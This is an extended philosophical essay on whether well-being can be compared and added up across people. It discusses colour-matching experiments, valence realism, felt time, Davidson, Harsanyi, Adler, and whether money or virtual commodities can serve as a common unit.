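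### Matching colours without their names

Some psychologists now treat the question about red as partly experimental. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to judge how pairs of colours looked. They used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. No participant judged more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time into one map per group, with similar-looking colours close together.

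The usual way to compare two such maps is to check one group's distance between red and pink against the other group's distance between red and pink. But this takes for granted that red corresponds to red. Kawakita and colleagues removed the names and had an algorithm pair up the points using only the distances within each map. In simplified form, if D_ij is the distance between colours i and j on the first map, and D′ gives the distances on the second, the algorithm looks for the pairing π that makes

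Σ (D_ij − D′_π(i)π(j))²

as small as possible. (The real algorithm works with probabilities of pairing.) The researchers then put the names back and checked how many colours had found themselves. These are the averages over 20 random pairs of groups:

| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
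| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The older method would have made typical and colour-blind people look fairly alike, since the distances on their maps correlated at 0.66 in one example. But reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map, and Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference is probably why the maps didn't match.

Suppose colour experience is asymmetrical and one person has red and green swapped. If she judges similarity by how the colours look to her, her map will differ from other people's, and the algorithm may pair her red with their green. The results count against such swaps being the norm. A few inverted people could still go undetected in a group of 128, and the researchers said in a University of Tokyo press release that they could say nothing about individual differences. They estimate that studying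 those differences would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person. No number of judgements would reveal a swap along a perfect axis of symmetry, because all the distances between colours would stay the same.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to press coverage that took the study as strong evidence that people have the same experiences of colour. He argues that two people's experiences might have the same structure even if every colour looked different to them. Kawakita and colleagues would largely agree, since they treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They note that the same method can match a language model's colour judgements to those of people with typical vision, and they don't take this as evidence that the model sees anything. According to Science News' *Your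 red is my red, at least to our brains*, Andreas Bartels and Michael Bannert used brain imaging and found that responses to colours differed little among 15 people, but Bartels said this couldn't show how it feels to see red.

A match doesn't measure intensity, which is the more serious gap for adding up well-being. If we multiply every distance on the second map by some positive number c and expand the square, the sums of the D² and c²D′² terms are the same for every pairing. Only the cross term, −2c Σ D_ij D′_π(i)π(j), depends on the pairing, so the best pairing is the one that makes Σ D_ij D′_π(i)π(j) largest, whatever the value of c. If all the differences between Ben's experiences were a thousand times as vivid as Ann's, the algorithm would still pair their colours the same way.

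This is harmless in a study of colour, but it also happens in studies of feelings. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), which relays reporting by New Scientist, says researchers have extended structural testing to emotions, using videos chosen to evoke particular feelings. Even people with alexithymia, who struggle to put their emotions into words, could distinguish fine shades of feeling. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) uses the matching algorithm to compare human emotion ratings with those of AI models. Its measure of similarity depends on the mix of emotions a clip evokes and ignores how high the ratings are overall. The researchers then adjusted the two sets of similarities "to remove global scale or bias differences". Two people who felt the same mix of fear and delight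 during a clip would therefore match on it, even if it barely affected one and overwhelmed the other.

### Is there one scale of pleasure?

Realists about valence believe in the quantity that structural matching leaves out. They think every pleasant or unpleasant experience, in any subject, has an intrinsic place on one dimension from agony through indifference to bliss, whatever anyone believes about it. "Ann is in more pain than Ben" would then be true or false in the same way as "Ann's tea is hotter than Ben's".

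A realist about valence need not be a hedonist. Sumner (1996) distinguishes hedonism as a theory of what motivates people, of what is valuable, and of welfare. Someone could reject all three theories and still think that pleasantness is a single real quantity. But a hedonist about welfare who wants to add up welfare across lives needs realism about valence or something very like it.

People seem to compare unlike pleasures. They can say whether they enjoyed the bath more than the concert, so presumably they are comparing something. An animal that has to choose between eating and fleeing must also somehow weigh hunger against fear. These observations make it plausible that each subject has one scale, but they don't show that any two subjects have the same one, because Ann's brain has to weigh her hunger against her fear but never against Ben's hunger.

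A law of nature that covered all subjects would give them a common measure, and *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) proposes such a law. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly a small change in each part of a system affects every other part. Roughly, valence is proposed to be the rate at which the logarithm of the table's overall scale changes, counting only the change that comes from the system's internal signals about its own condition. The logarithm matters for comparing subjects because its rate of change, (ds/dt)/s for a scale s, stays the same when s is multiplied by a constant. A system whose scale doubles in a second gets the same figure whether it started large or small, so a bee and a human would share a unit.

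This is the right kind of law, but it is still a hypothesis. In one experiment, a system that learned to sustain its body came to register damage in proportion to how much it harmed the whole system. Pain ought to behave this way, but the result doesn't establish that the registered value is the amount of pain, because doubling the value might quadruple the pain. Both interpretations would rank all pains in the same order but give different ratios between them, and we need those ratios to add pains together.

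The traditional objection to realism is that pleasures are too varied. Quenching a thirst, solving a mathematical problem and hearing that one's child is happy don't seem to have any one feeling in common. In her undergraduate thesis, *How Well Can We Measure Well-Being?*, Lu-Lerner (2020) similarly argues that the many shades of happiness and suffering may not fit on one axis, though she thinks well-being is measurable in theory. Realists can answer that sounds are just as varied, yet every sound has a loudness. The Jacobian proposal treats valence like loudness, so something other than valence distinguishes fear from disgust.

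I think the comparison with loudness shows that variety is compatible with a single dimension, though it isn't evidence that one exists. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda leaves open whether "felt intensity" refers to a single dimension.

Pleasure and displeasure may well be separate dimensions of feeling. *Do bots feel bad?* distinguishes a bipolar view, on which they lie on either side of one zero, from a unipolar view, on which each has its own dimension. Suppose the unipolar view is right, and that over one afternoon Ann has 5 units of pleasure and 3 of displeasure while Ben has 4 and 1. If a unit of displeasure cancels k units of pleasure, Ann's total is 5 − 3k and Ben's is 4 − k. Ann's total is higher if k is below one half, and Ben's is higher if k is above it. So even if Ann and Ben share both units, we can't say who had the better afternoon without a rate of exchange between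 pleasure and displeasure. We wouldn't need a rate if Ann had more pleasure and less displeasure than Ben, because her total would then be higher at any positive k.

### Clock time and felt time

To add up pains, we also need to know how long they last. On the simplest view, a pain of constant intensity contributes its intensity multiplied by its duration, which a clock can measure. Duration seems to be the only part of the sum that a shared world settles without dispute.

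But time can seem to pass faster or slower than it does by the clock. Suppose Ann and Ben each have ten minutes of equally intense pain, and Ben's ten minutes feel like twenty. Their pains are equally bad if we measure by the clock, but Ben's is twice as bad if we measure by felt time. The choice of measure could matter a good deal when comparing species. A researcher at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies animal welfare among other things, puts the chance of morally relevant differences between species in the experience of time at about 70 per cent. This figure is a judgement, not a measurement, and according to Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time*, it draws on human reports of altered time and on differences in animals' behaviour, neurology and temporal resolution. On this view, an animal with a faster rate of experience has more subjective moments of pain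 in each minute.

Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, grants that felt duration is the intuitive choice for measuring how long an experience lasts, since we assess how well a life goes from the subject's own perspective. But he argues that no account of what felt duration is makes this choice plausible. If it is how long an experience seems in retrospect to have lasted, then taking a pill in the morning could make the previous night's pain shorter, and so less bad, without changing anything the person felt at the time.

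Another account divides experience into frames, like a film, so that a creature with more frames per second has more experience per second. Mogensen replies that if more frames make a pain worse because the pain fills more clock time, then clock time still determines how bad the pain is. This reply assumes that frames have some length. If they are instantaneous, we can only count them, and a creature with twice as many painful frames would have twice as much pain. The frame theorist can therefore avoid the objection, but only if experience comes in instants, and each instant would still need an intensity.

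I find Mogensen's challenge strong. A fast brain and a slow brain may still feel different amounts of pain in a minute, since their pain may differ in intensity. But anyone who counts both felt time and intensity has to show that they aren't counting one difference twice.

### One pain, two subjects

We usually assume that each experience belongs to exactly one subject, so that adding up everyone's pains counts each pain once. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, may be an exception. A bridge of tissue connects their thalamuses, parts of the brain that relay sensory signals, and seems to let sensations pass between the twins. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, which their family discovered when Tatiana tried to scrape ketchup off her own tongue although she wasn't eating any.

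Krista's tasting may cause a second, matching taste in Tatiana, in which case there are two experiences, which would be added as usual. Or the twins may share a single taste. If two people could share a single pain of intensity 6 in this way, should it add 6 or 12 to the total?

If you and a friend shared the feeling in one hand and someone hit it with a hammer, two people would be in severe pain. Counting the pain only once seems unfair to both of you, which suggests counting subjects. But Ben would still be conscious without any one of his brain cells, so perhaps Ben with that cell and Ben without it are already two overlapping subjects. A large man with more brain cells than a small one would then contain more subjects. Counting subjects would therefore have the absurd implication that hitting the large man's hand is worse for that reason alone.

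One way to satisfy both intuitions is to count each experience once, but to place most of the badness of a pain in the wider experience around it. You and your friend share the sensation in the hand but not the fear, the anger or the worry about work, so most of what is bad about the blow happens twice. The overlapping subjects within Ben share nearly everything, so almost nothing happens twice. The ketchup example fits this view well, because the same taste seems to be part of a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana. The solution is less convincing if a sensation can be unpleasant regardless of the experience around it. And the philosopher Javier-Castellanos objects to counting pains, because pains are bad only in being bad for the beings who have them.

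We might learn from a complete physical description of the twins whether there is one experience or two. But we still wouldn't know whether to count a shared experience once or twice, however accurately we measured its intensity or duration.

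## Can we compare people by interpreting them or imagining being them?

We judge which of two crying children is more upset without knowing any law that links brains to feelings. We watch what people do, listen to what they say, and sometimes imagine being them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that understanding another person already involves comparing that person's interests with one's own. If he was right, economists who grant that Ann and Ben have preferences but deny that anyone can compare those preferences are relying on such comparisons themselves.

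### Davidson's argument from interpretation

Davidson made his case in "Judging Interpersonal Interests" (1986), reprinted with slight changes in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). It rests on his account of thought. A creature that believes something must grasp that the belief could be mistaken, so it needs some idea of how things are regardless of what it believes. Davidson held that only creatures that communicate can have this idea. For example, two people watching a hedge each react to a rabbit that runs out of it, and also to the other's reaction. When one of them later shouts "rabbit" at a cat, the other can treat this as a mistake about something they both see. Davidson called this triangulation. On his view, knowledge of our own minds, of the world and of other minds each depends on the other two, so we don't start from private sensations and work outwards.

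Suppose Ann meets Ben, who speaks no language she knows. Hail starts to fall, and Ben says a word and runs indoors. Ann can guess that the word means "hail", but only by assuming that he believes it is hailing and would rather not be hit. If he might believe anything and want anything, every guess would fit what he did. So she has to assume that he mostly believes what she thinks is true and mostly wants things that make sense to her. She may later discover that he values honour far above safety, but only if they already agree about much else, including what counts as danger.

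The argument about comparison then takes three steps:

1. Nobody can attribute beliefs and desires to a person without also attributing evaluations.
2. To make sense of another person's attitudes, an interpreter has to fit them, to some degree, into her own scheme, which includes her own evaluations.
3. So anyone who understands another person already has a basis for comparing that person's interests with her own.

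Ann uses her own values as the standard, which seems to make the comparison subjective. Davidson replies that this would be a defect only if we had some idea of what Ben's desires are really like that was independent of the best interpretation of him. He thinks we have no such idea, and concludes that the best interpretation is as objective as anything about the mind can be. He does not claim that it would settle the difficult cases.

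### A shared subject matter without a shared unit

Ann almost certainly needs some common ground with Ben to understand him, but that common ground may not include the strength of his desires. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports Weintraub's 1998 objection that we can interpret someone's behaviour without being able to compare the intensity of their preferences with ours. On Weintraub's reading, Davidson's account requires only that we assign everyone the same scale, with the same top and bottom.

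In the hailstorm example, Ann might watch Ben for several weeks and work out that he minds hail twice as much as being late and six times as much as getting wet. These ratios only compare Ben's own dislikes with each other. If he felt everything a thousand times as strongly, he would still run indoors at the same moment and say the same word, and Ann's interpretation would fit him just as well. So interpretation gives Ann and Ben a common subject matter, such as pain, danger and weather, and perhaps similar priorities, but it doesn't determine the multiplier needed for unit comparability.

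Ann also has other evidence, such as how loudly Ben yells when a hailstone hits him. But she can use yells to compare their pain only if equally loud yells go with equal pain in both of them, and that is the point in dispute. Davidson could answer that if no evidence bears on the multiplier, there is no fact about it that we are missing. That would answer the sceptic who says the truth is hidden, but it would not supply a common unit, because it implies that no fact about Ben makes one multiplier correct.

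In *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2011), Mauro Rossi tries to repair Davidson's argument. A transcendental argument starts from something the sceptic accepts, in this case that we correctly interpret one another, and claims that something else must be true for this to be possible. Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that, roughly, ambitious arguments of this type show at most what we must believe, and that such a belief could still be false. Rossi thinks Davidson's argument fails as stated, partly for this reason, but that a reformulated version still has some force against the sceptic.

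In Gandjour's account of the new version, we interpret people by relying on a "principle of similarity", the belief that others would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. If this belief is justified, and if it covers the strength of preferences as well as their order, then we can compare strengths. Both conditions are substantial. To make sense of Ben in the hail, Ann needs him to resemble her in what he wants and in his priorities, but not in overall strength of feeling. The similarity that interpretation relies on may therefore be weaker than the similarity that comparison requires.

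### Hidden answers and missing answers

Christian List's *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002) gives precise terms for the difference between a comparison whose answer is hidden and one that has no answer. A theory is underdetermined if the evidence is consistent with both it and some incompatible theory. It is indeterminate if there is also no independent fact about which theory is true.

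Doubling all of Ben's utilities changes how his gains compare with Ann's but not what he will choose, so we can't determine the comparison from his choices. List argues that comparisons would remain underdetermined in this way even if we had the strongest possible evidence, including both choices and observable signs of feeling.

Whether they are also indeterminate depends on what the world contains. List borrows the contrast from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine thought that rival theories in physics might fit all possible observations, though one of them could still be true. But he thought that two linguists could write incompatible manuals for translating a language, each fitting everything the speakers say and do, and that no further fact would make either manual the right one.

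Yet people translate all the time, because long-standing linguistic conventions settle which manual they use. List concludes that economists are wrong to infer that comparisons are impossible because they are not empirically meaningful. He suggests that we can choose between rival comparisons without being arbitrary, either by giving certain states of affairs normative significance or by positing a fixed connection between utility and something observable. For instance, we might decide that being free from hunger counts equally in everybody's life, or assume that a given level of some stress hormone always goes with a given amount of distress.

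List is right that the economists' "hence" is a mistake. But the parallel with translation gives less support when we ask what makes a comparison true. A translation manual is good enough if it lets speakers trade and argue with each other, whereas a comparison of pains may decide which of two patients gets the only dose of morphine. If there is a fact about who suffers more, a convention can get it wrong. If there is no such fact, the convention can't be wrong, but then the ranking comes from the convention rather than from the patients' shared reality. A posited connection with a hormone would be more than a convention if it were a law of nature, but then we would need evidence for the law.

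List also describes a comparison that does not require a common unit, only a zero that means the same thing for everyone, such as the point where pleasure turns into pain. If Ann is at +3 and Ben is at −2, Ann is better off, and multiplying either person's numbers by any positive amount will not change that. But multiplying only Ben's numbers can still change whether a gain of his exceeds a loss of hers. Gandjour makes a similar complaint about Rossi's account. He argues that when two people are in different circumstances, the account yields a zero and the relative strengths of each person's preferences, but a utilitarian also needs to know how far satisfying one person's preference makes up for frustrating another's.

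### Simulating another mind

The problem of other minds underlies all this, since I have access to my own headache and never to yours. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, argues that economists turned from pleasures to choices largely to avoid this problem, since anyone can see what you order in a restaurant. He doubts that this worked, because to count "I'd like coffee" as a choice and not as talking in one's sleep, an observer must already infer something about the speaker's mind. Two people might also each have the option they would choose above all others while one is happy and the other depressed. On a theory based only on choices, the depression is irrelevant to how well they are doing.

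Imagining being someone might give us access to their feelings themselves. Theories of how people read each other's minds fall into two main groups. Theory-theorists hold that we apply tacit psychological principles, such as that thirsty people who see water will usually drink. Simulation theorists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that we use our own minds as models. To predict what Ben will do, Ann pretends to have his beliefs and desires, works out what she would then decide, and predicts that he will decide the same. Goldman's version is a hybrid in which theory supplements simulation.

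If Ann can simulate Ben's headache, she seems able to compare it with her own, since the simulated pain and her own are both in her mind. But the simulation is accurate only to the extent that their minds are alike. Some differences are easy to correct for. In one of List's examples, a British lover of Marmite, a salty yeast spread, is cooking for someone who finds it revolting. Imagining himself eating Marmite would badly mislead him, so he should imagine eating something that revolts him. This gets the kind of reaction right, but it gives his guest's disgust the strength his own would have. If the guest feels disgust ten times as strongly, he can't learn that from the simulation.

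We also can't check the strength by testing the predictions that simulations make, because Ben would make the same choices however strong his feelings were overall. Even a long record of successful predictions, which is good evidence that two minds share their priorities, is no evidence that their feelings are equally strong overall.

Simulation therefore needs a separate argument that people feel things about equally strongly. John Harsanyi, the economist who did most to develop the imaginative approach, gave a pragmatic one. According to Gandjour, he defended the assumption that people are similar as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. This is reasonable for two adults with ordinary human brains, since Jevons's thousandfold difference would need a cause and we know of none. But the assumption is weakest where comparison matters most, between people whose brains, illnesses or histories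 differ in ways that might affect how strongly they feel. To compare them, we would need to know which of those differences affect strength of feeling.

Sevilla thinks that brain science could supply this. He proposes that certain types of brain state correspond to certain evaluative attitudes, in which a person finds her life or some part of it good or bad. If a given type of brain state always goes with the same attitude at the same strength, we could compare people without reading minds or trusting our imagination. List suggests positing this kind of connection. It also requires the further law we needed to compare brains that are not duplicates. Sevilla leaves open whether any single attitude has an intensity that measures a person's overall well-being.

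### Harsanyi's extended preferences

Harsanyi used imagination to compare being one person with being another, which prediction alone can't do. An ordinary preference ranks outcomes, as when Ann prefers a world with a new park to one without it. An extended preference ranks pairs, each made up of a person and an outcome. For example, an observer might prefer being Ann in outcome x to being Ben in outcome y. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, writes this as a preference for (x; Ann) over (y; Ben).

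Harsanyi asks the observer to imagine having Ann's tastes as well as her income, health, education and position. He calls this "imaginative empathy". An observer who hates opera should not mark down Ann's life for its many evenings at the opera if Ann loves them. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance requires an observer who compares two outcomes for Ann to rank them as Ann does.

This approach can produce a unit, because one mind now ranks everyone's lives. The trick is to include gambles. Suppose that an observer is indifferent between being Cy for certain and taking a fair coin toss between being Ann and being Ben. If v gives the value of each life, then

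v(Cy) = ½ v(Ann) + ½ v(Ben),

and so v(Ann) − v(Cy) = v(Cy) − v(Ben). The step from Ben's life up to Cy's is as large as the step from Cy's up to Ann's. Differences between lives can then be compared just like differences within one life, and the free multiplier that each person had separately is gone. Harsanyi went on to use such numbers in his defence of utilitarianism.

Before the observer can rank anything, she has to know what each life is like for the person living it. Sevilla objects that the approach assumes our preferences are perfectly sympathetic, and so begs the question of how we know other minds. The observer's coin toss measures how she weighs the pains she imagines. If Ben's real pain is stronger than the pain she imagines, her ranking is a precise comparison of imagined pains rather than real ones.

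### Two observers, one pair of lives

Harsanyi also needed all observers to have the same extended preferences, and he offered a reason to expect this, usually called the similarity postulate. People's preferences have causes, such as their biology and personal history. Two people with the same biology and history would have the same preferences, including extended ones. Harsanyi thought that if we include these causes in the description of each life, everyone will rank the fully described lives alike.

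Suppose Ann, in outcome x, is a celebrated violinist who sleeps badly and has few friends. Ben, in outcome y, is a postman with a close family and an ambition he gave up at twenty. Eve, in outcome z, is in prison with a painful, untreated illness. Two observers, Cara and Dev, know everything about these lives, including how much Ann prizes music and Ben his family. They agree on which possible life is best and which is worst, and assign these 1 and 0. An observer gives a life 0.8 if they are indifferent between living it and taking a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

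| Life | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Ann in x | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ben in y | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Eve in z | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Cara would rather be Ann and Dev would rather be Ben. Perhaps Cara grew up among ambitious people and Dev among contented ones. The similarity postulate implies that each would agree with the other if they had the other's biology and history. Even if this is true, it gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

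In his 1998 essay *Extended Preferences*, the philosopher John Broome argued that Harsanyi had confused the causes of a preference with its object, which is what the preference ranks. We can include everything that made Ann love music in the description of her life, and everything that made Ben love his family in the description of his. But Cara ranks the first description above the second because of her own upbringing, which is in neither of them. Another person, shaped by different causes, can rank the same descriptions differently.

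Averaging the observers' numbers does not solve the problem. Cara's and Dev's numbers average 0.6 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben, which makes the two lives equally good, although neither observer believes that. If we count Dev's numbers double, Ben's life is rated better. We could stretch or shrink Cara's or Dev's scale without changing how either of them ranks any lives or gambles, and the same was true of Ann's and Ben's scales. To average the observers' numbers, we therefore need an exchange rate between their scales, which is what we originally lacked for Ann and Ben.

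In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2018), Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman defend extended preferences against the charge that they make no sense, but doubt that such preferences can help anyone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one prefers. They argue that, depending on how such a theorist develops the idea, it will conflict with the ordinary preference theory, yield too few comparisons between people, or bring odd and unwelcome commitments.

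Our example illustrates the first two horns. Suppose Ann would rather be a lonely violinist than a sociable music teacher, and Dev ranks these two possible lives of hers the other way. If we follow Dev, Ann is better off with the life she likes less, which a preference theorist must deny. The principle of acceptance would rule out Dev's ranking, but it applies only to comparisons between one person's possible lives. When Cara and Dev disagree about whether Ann or Ben is better off, neither Ann nor Ben has a ranking that everybody must accept. We could count only the comparisons on which all observers agree, but then we could not compare Ann with Ben.

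### Adler's sympathetic observers

Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, thinks Harsanyi's approach fails even for a single observer. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, trying to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Sue could perhaps have been a man, a monarch or a playwright, but on a plausible view of personal identity, nobody born in the first century BC could have been Sue. So she would have to say which of two impossible situations she prefers.

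She might try to compare the two lives without the features she couldn't have had. But those features may include much of a person's psychology, if the people we could have been must share many of our memories and experiences. She might instead think "I am Cleopatra" in pretence, as an actor does. But then she is ranking stories, and people like stories for reasons unrelated to well-being. Adler's Sue would rather live as a contented accountant than as an addict killed at fifty just as she resolves to recover, yet she may find the addict's life the better story. If Sue had amnesia, she could take "I am Cleopatra" as a real possibility, but she would also lack the self-knowledge she needs to examine where her preferences came from.

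A hedonist could also reply that Sue can ignore birth dates and monuments and compare only what the two lives feel like. Adler answers with "Fakespeare", who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including the belief that his plays are great, but writes junk. Adler thinks Shakespeare has much the better life. Hedonists will disagree, since the two men have the same experiences and therefore the same valence. But hedonists still face the problem about simulation, because Sue has to imagine the feelings at the right strength.

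Adler's second complaint is that an observer may have the wrong kind of preference. An observer who cares about justice might prefer being a criminal who spends many years in prison to being one who got away with it. It doesn't follow that the prisoner is better off.

Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, meaning care and concern for someone. To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, Sue asks which one she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. She no longer has to imagine being anyone else, and her interest in justice or drama no longer affects the comparison. Adler does not require Sue to defer to Cleopatra's wishes, so Sue might rank a healthy outcome above a more enjoyable one that Cleopatra prefers. Readers who find this too paternalistic can add a rule that each person's self-interested preferences determine which outcome is better for her.

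Adler changes his method for comparisons between people, because nobody can care only about Ann and only about Ben at the same time. He instead asks the observer to judge directly whether Ann in x is at least as well off as Ben in y. He admits that explaining comparisons of well-being by judgements about those comparisons is circular, but he denies that the circle is vicious. Similarly, we can say that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers, and still learn something by asking people what looks red to them.

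One way to combine the judgements is what Adler calls the Pooling Rule, under which Ann in x is at least as well off as Ben in y if and only if every observer thinks so. Cara and Dev both put Eve last, so Eve is worse off than both Ann and Ben. They rank Ann and Ben in opposite orders, so the rule makes those two lives non-comparable. Pivato also left some pairs of people's conditions unranked, but allowed that there might be a hidden answer. Adler suggests a reason to think there is no hidden answer when observers disagree. If facts about well-being just are facts about what well-informed observers would agree on, then there is no fact about who is better off when they would not agree.

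The analogy with redness is hard to extend to pain. Suppose that Ben feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ann. If the observers' good information includes this, there was already a fact about how Ann's and Ben's feelings compare, and the observers merely report it. If it doesn't, they could all agree that Ann's migraine is worse than Ben's grazed knee and all be wrong. Adler's account does better with the disagreement between Cara and Dev, who know how both lives feel and differ only about whether achievement makes up for loneliness.

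Ranking lives also isn't enough to add up their well-being. To compare gains and losses, Adler considers either having observers judge the sizes directly or inferring the sizes from the observers' attitudes to gambles, as Harsanyi did. The second method assumes that observers are neutral about risk to well-being. Suppose an observer thinks three possible lives for Ann contain 0, 25 and 100 units of well-being, but is cautious on her behalf and values gambles by the square roots, 0, 5 and 10. The observer will be indifferent between the middle life and a coin toss between the other two. We would then infer that the middle life is halfway between them, though the observer thinks the upper step is three times as large as the lower one. Adler doesn't find such caution incoherent and leaves the choice between the two methods open. Gandjour concludes that Adler's account, like Davidson's and Rossi's,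 supports only ordinal comparisons between people.

### Bringing observers closer together

Some disagreements between observers may come from how they picture lives or use words, and we might be able to reduce those. de Boer (2024), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, first asks why people's comparisons converge in easy cases. He then looks for a way to increase agreement in a harder case, where people agree much less, using life satisfaction and vignettes, two tools from happiness research. He reconsiders the ideas of Harsanyi and of the economist Serge Kolm, who also sought a common ranking behind people's different tastes.

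A vignette is a short description of an imaginary person's life, which every participant rates on the same scale. If Cara gives a lonely but successful lawyer 8 out of 10 and Dev gives her 4, we learn that their dispute about Ann is part of a wider disagreement about success and friendship. They can discuss that disagreement, or look at how satisfied people with lives like the lawyer's say they are. If they give the lawyer similar ratings, perhaps one of them had misunderstood Ann's circumstances.

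This kind of agreement would help a government choose between policies, and Adler's observers would be unanimous on more comparisons. But agreement about vignettes could not show that Ben is hypersensitive. When Ben and Ann rate a man with a broken leg, each imagines the pain as strongly as they would feel it themselves. If Ben feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ann does, the broken leg takes up the same share of his scale as of hers, so they both rate it 3.

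## Can goods, money or sensory thresholds serve as the unit?

We can calibrate two thermometers with unknown scales by putting both in the same melting ice and then in the same boiling water. Vignettes can't calibrate feelings this way. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 remark that we don't seem to have "any 'outside thing' which can be measured by both persons" to show how their units are related. A generation later, Narens and Luce (1983) saw only modest progress on the problem.

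Ann and Ben share a world of things outside both their minds, such as pounds, loaves of bread and grains of sugar. But the ice calibrates the thermometers only because it is equally cold for both. If Ann and Ben each receive a pound, it may do one of them far more good than the other.

### Money

Suppose a council is deciding whether to put up a street lamp. Ann would pay up to £30 to have it. Ben would pay up to £20 to avoid it, because it would shine into his bedroom. Measured in pounds, the lamp does £10 more good than harm.

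This calculation works best if each person's utility rises one for one with money:

u(q, m) = v(q) + m

Here m is the person's money and v(q) is the value they place on everything else. Economists call such a function quasilinear. Ann's £30 then measures the strength of her preference, however rich she is, and Ben's £20 does the same for him.

But the formula values everyone's pound at 1 simply because m has no multiplier, and we can't infer what Ben's multiplier should be from what he would pay. So even in this favourable case, we can use money to set an exchange rate between Ann and Ben only if we have already decided that a pound counts equally whoever has it.

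That decision is hard to defend when incomes are very unequal. Suppose everybody's utility is the logarithm of their income. An extra £1,000 then raises the utility of someone on £10,000 by 0.095, and of someone on £100,000 by 0.010, so it is worth almost ten times as much to the poorer person. Adding up pounds treats the two gains as equal. Robbins would object that we can't justify using one curve for two people, but he would have no better reason to treat their pounds as equal.

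Ng agrees that a dollar is worth much more to the poor, but recommends counting all dollars equally when a government evaluates a particular project. In his example, a project costs the poor $5 million and benefits the rich by $8 million. The poor may well lose more utility than the rich gain, but if the government also taxes the rich an extra $7 million and gives the poor an extra $6 million, both groups end up $1 million better off. Ng argues that redistributing through general taxation wastes less than turning down projects like this one.

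Both groups gain from the whole package, so nobody has to compare utilities to see that it is an improvement. But if the government never makes the transfer, the $3 million surplus means only that the rich could have compensated the poor. Ng also accepts that a government must compare people's utilities to decide how progressive its taxes should be.

### Virtual commodities

Caradonna and Raines look for an outside thing that is more general than money. They begin with a transformation, φ_t, that turns any situation x into another situation, φ_t(x). For a physical good such as money, φ_t adds t pounds and leaves everything else alone. A family of these transformations, one for each feasible amount t, is a virtual commodity if adding nothing changes nothing, and if adding one amount and then another is the same as adding both at once:

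φ_0(x) = x

φ_s(φ_t(x)) = φ_(s+t)(x)

A virtual commodity doesn't have to be something you could buy. For example, it can be multiplying the quantity of everything in a shopping basket by eᵗ, which makes the basket about 1 per cent larger when t is 0.01. A virtual commodity is outside both Ann and Ben in the sense that it is defined without reference to what anybody wants, so someone who knew nothing about their tastes could still say what adding one unit would involve.

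Whether a commodity can measure a particular person's utility depends on that person's tastes. Caradonna and Raines set two tests. The person must always prefer more of the commodity to less, and adding the same amount to two options must never reverse the person's preference between them. Money often fails the second test. Suppose Ann would rather have £20 than £5 and a concert ticket. If we add £1,980 to each option, she might well prefer £1,985 and the ticket to £2,000.

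If a commodity passes both tests for Ann, there is a utility function representing her preferences for which

u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

in every situation x. An extra t units of the commodity then always raise her utility by t. The choice of commodity determines the function completely, except for an added constant. Caradonna and Raines call several people's utility functions interpersonally comparable if one virtual commodity satisfies this equation for all of them.

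In their first example, everyone has quasilinear preferences over two goods. The utility of person s is

uˢ(x¹, x²) = vˢ(x²) + x¹

where x¹ and x² are the amounts of the two goods, and the function vˢ can differ from person to person. Let φ_t add t units of the first good. Everyone's utility then rises by t, however much they have of either good and whatever they think of the second. A difference of 5 in Ann's utility and a difference of 5 in Ben's both stand for the value of five more units of the first good.

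Some groups of people have no common unit. If every change that Ann would welcome from some starting point would displease Ben, no commodity can be good for both of them from that point. Comparability in this sense is therefore a testable claim about people's preferences. A shared unit provides unit comparability, but not level comparability.

### Which unit should a planner use?

Arrow said of people's utilities that he had "no objection to adding them up if there's something to add". Caradonna and Raines, who quote him, prove that a planner who relies only on differences measured in a common unit, and who otherwise meets their version of Arrow's axioms, must rank options by the sum of everyone's utilities. Other theorists had derived similar results by assuming that units were comparable, whereas Caradonna and Raines say when a planner would be justified in assuming this.

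However, several units may fit the same people, and the sum can depend on which one the planner uses. Suppose a packet of tea is worth £3 to Ann and £1 to Ben, however much tea and money they have. The pound and the packet both pass the two tests for both people. Now consider a policy that would give Ann £2 and cost Ben £1.

| Unit | Ann's gain | Ben's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pound | 2 | 1 | +1 |
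| One packet of tea | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |

The policy is an improvement when measured in pounds but a mistake when measured in tea. Ann and Ben want the same things in both rows, and anyone can count pounds or packets. Caradonna and Raines accept that a planner needs further economic or ethical grounds to choose between admissible units.

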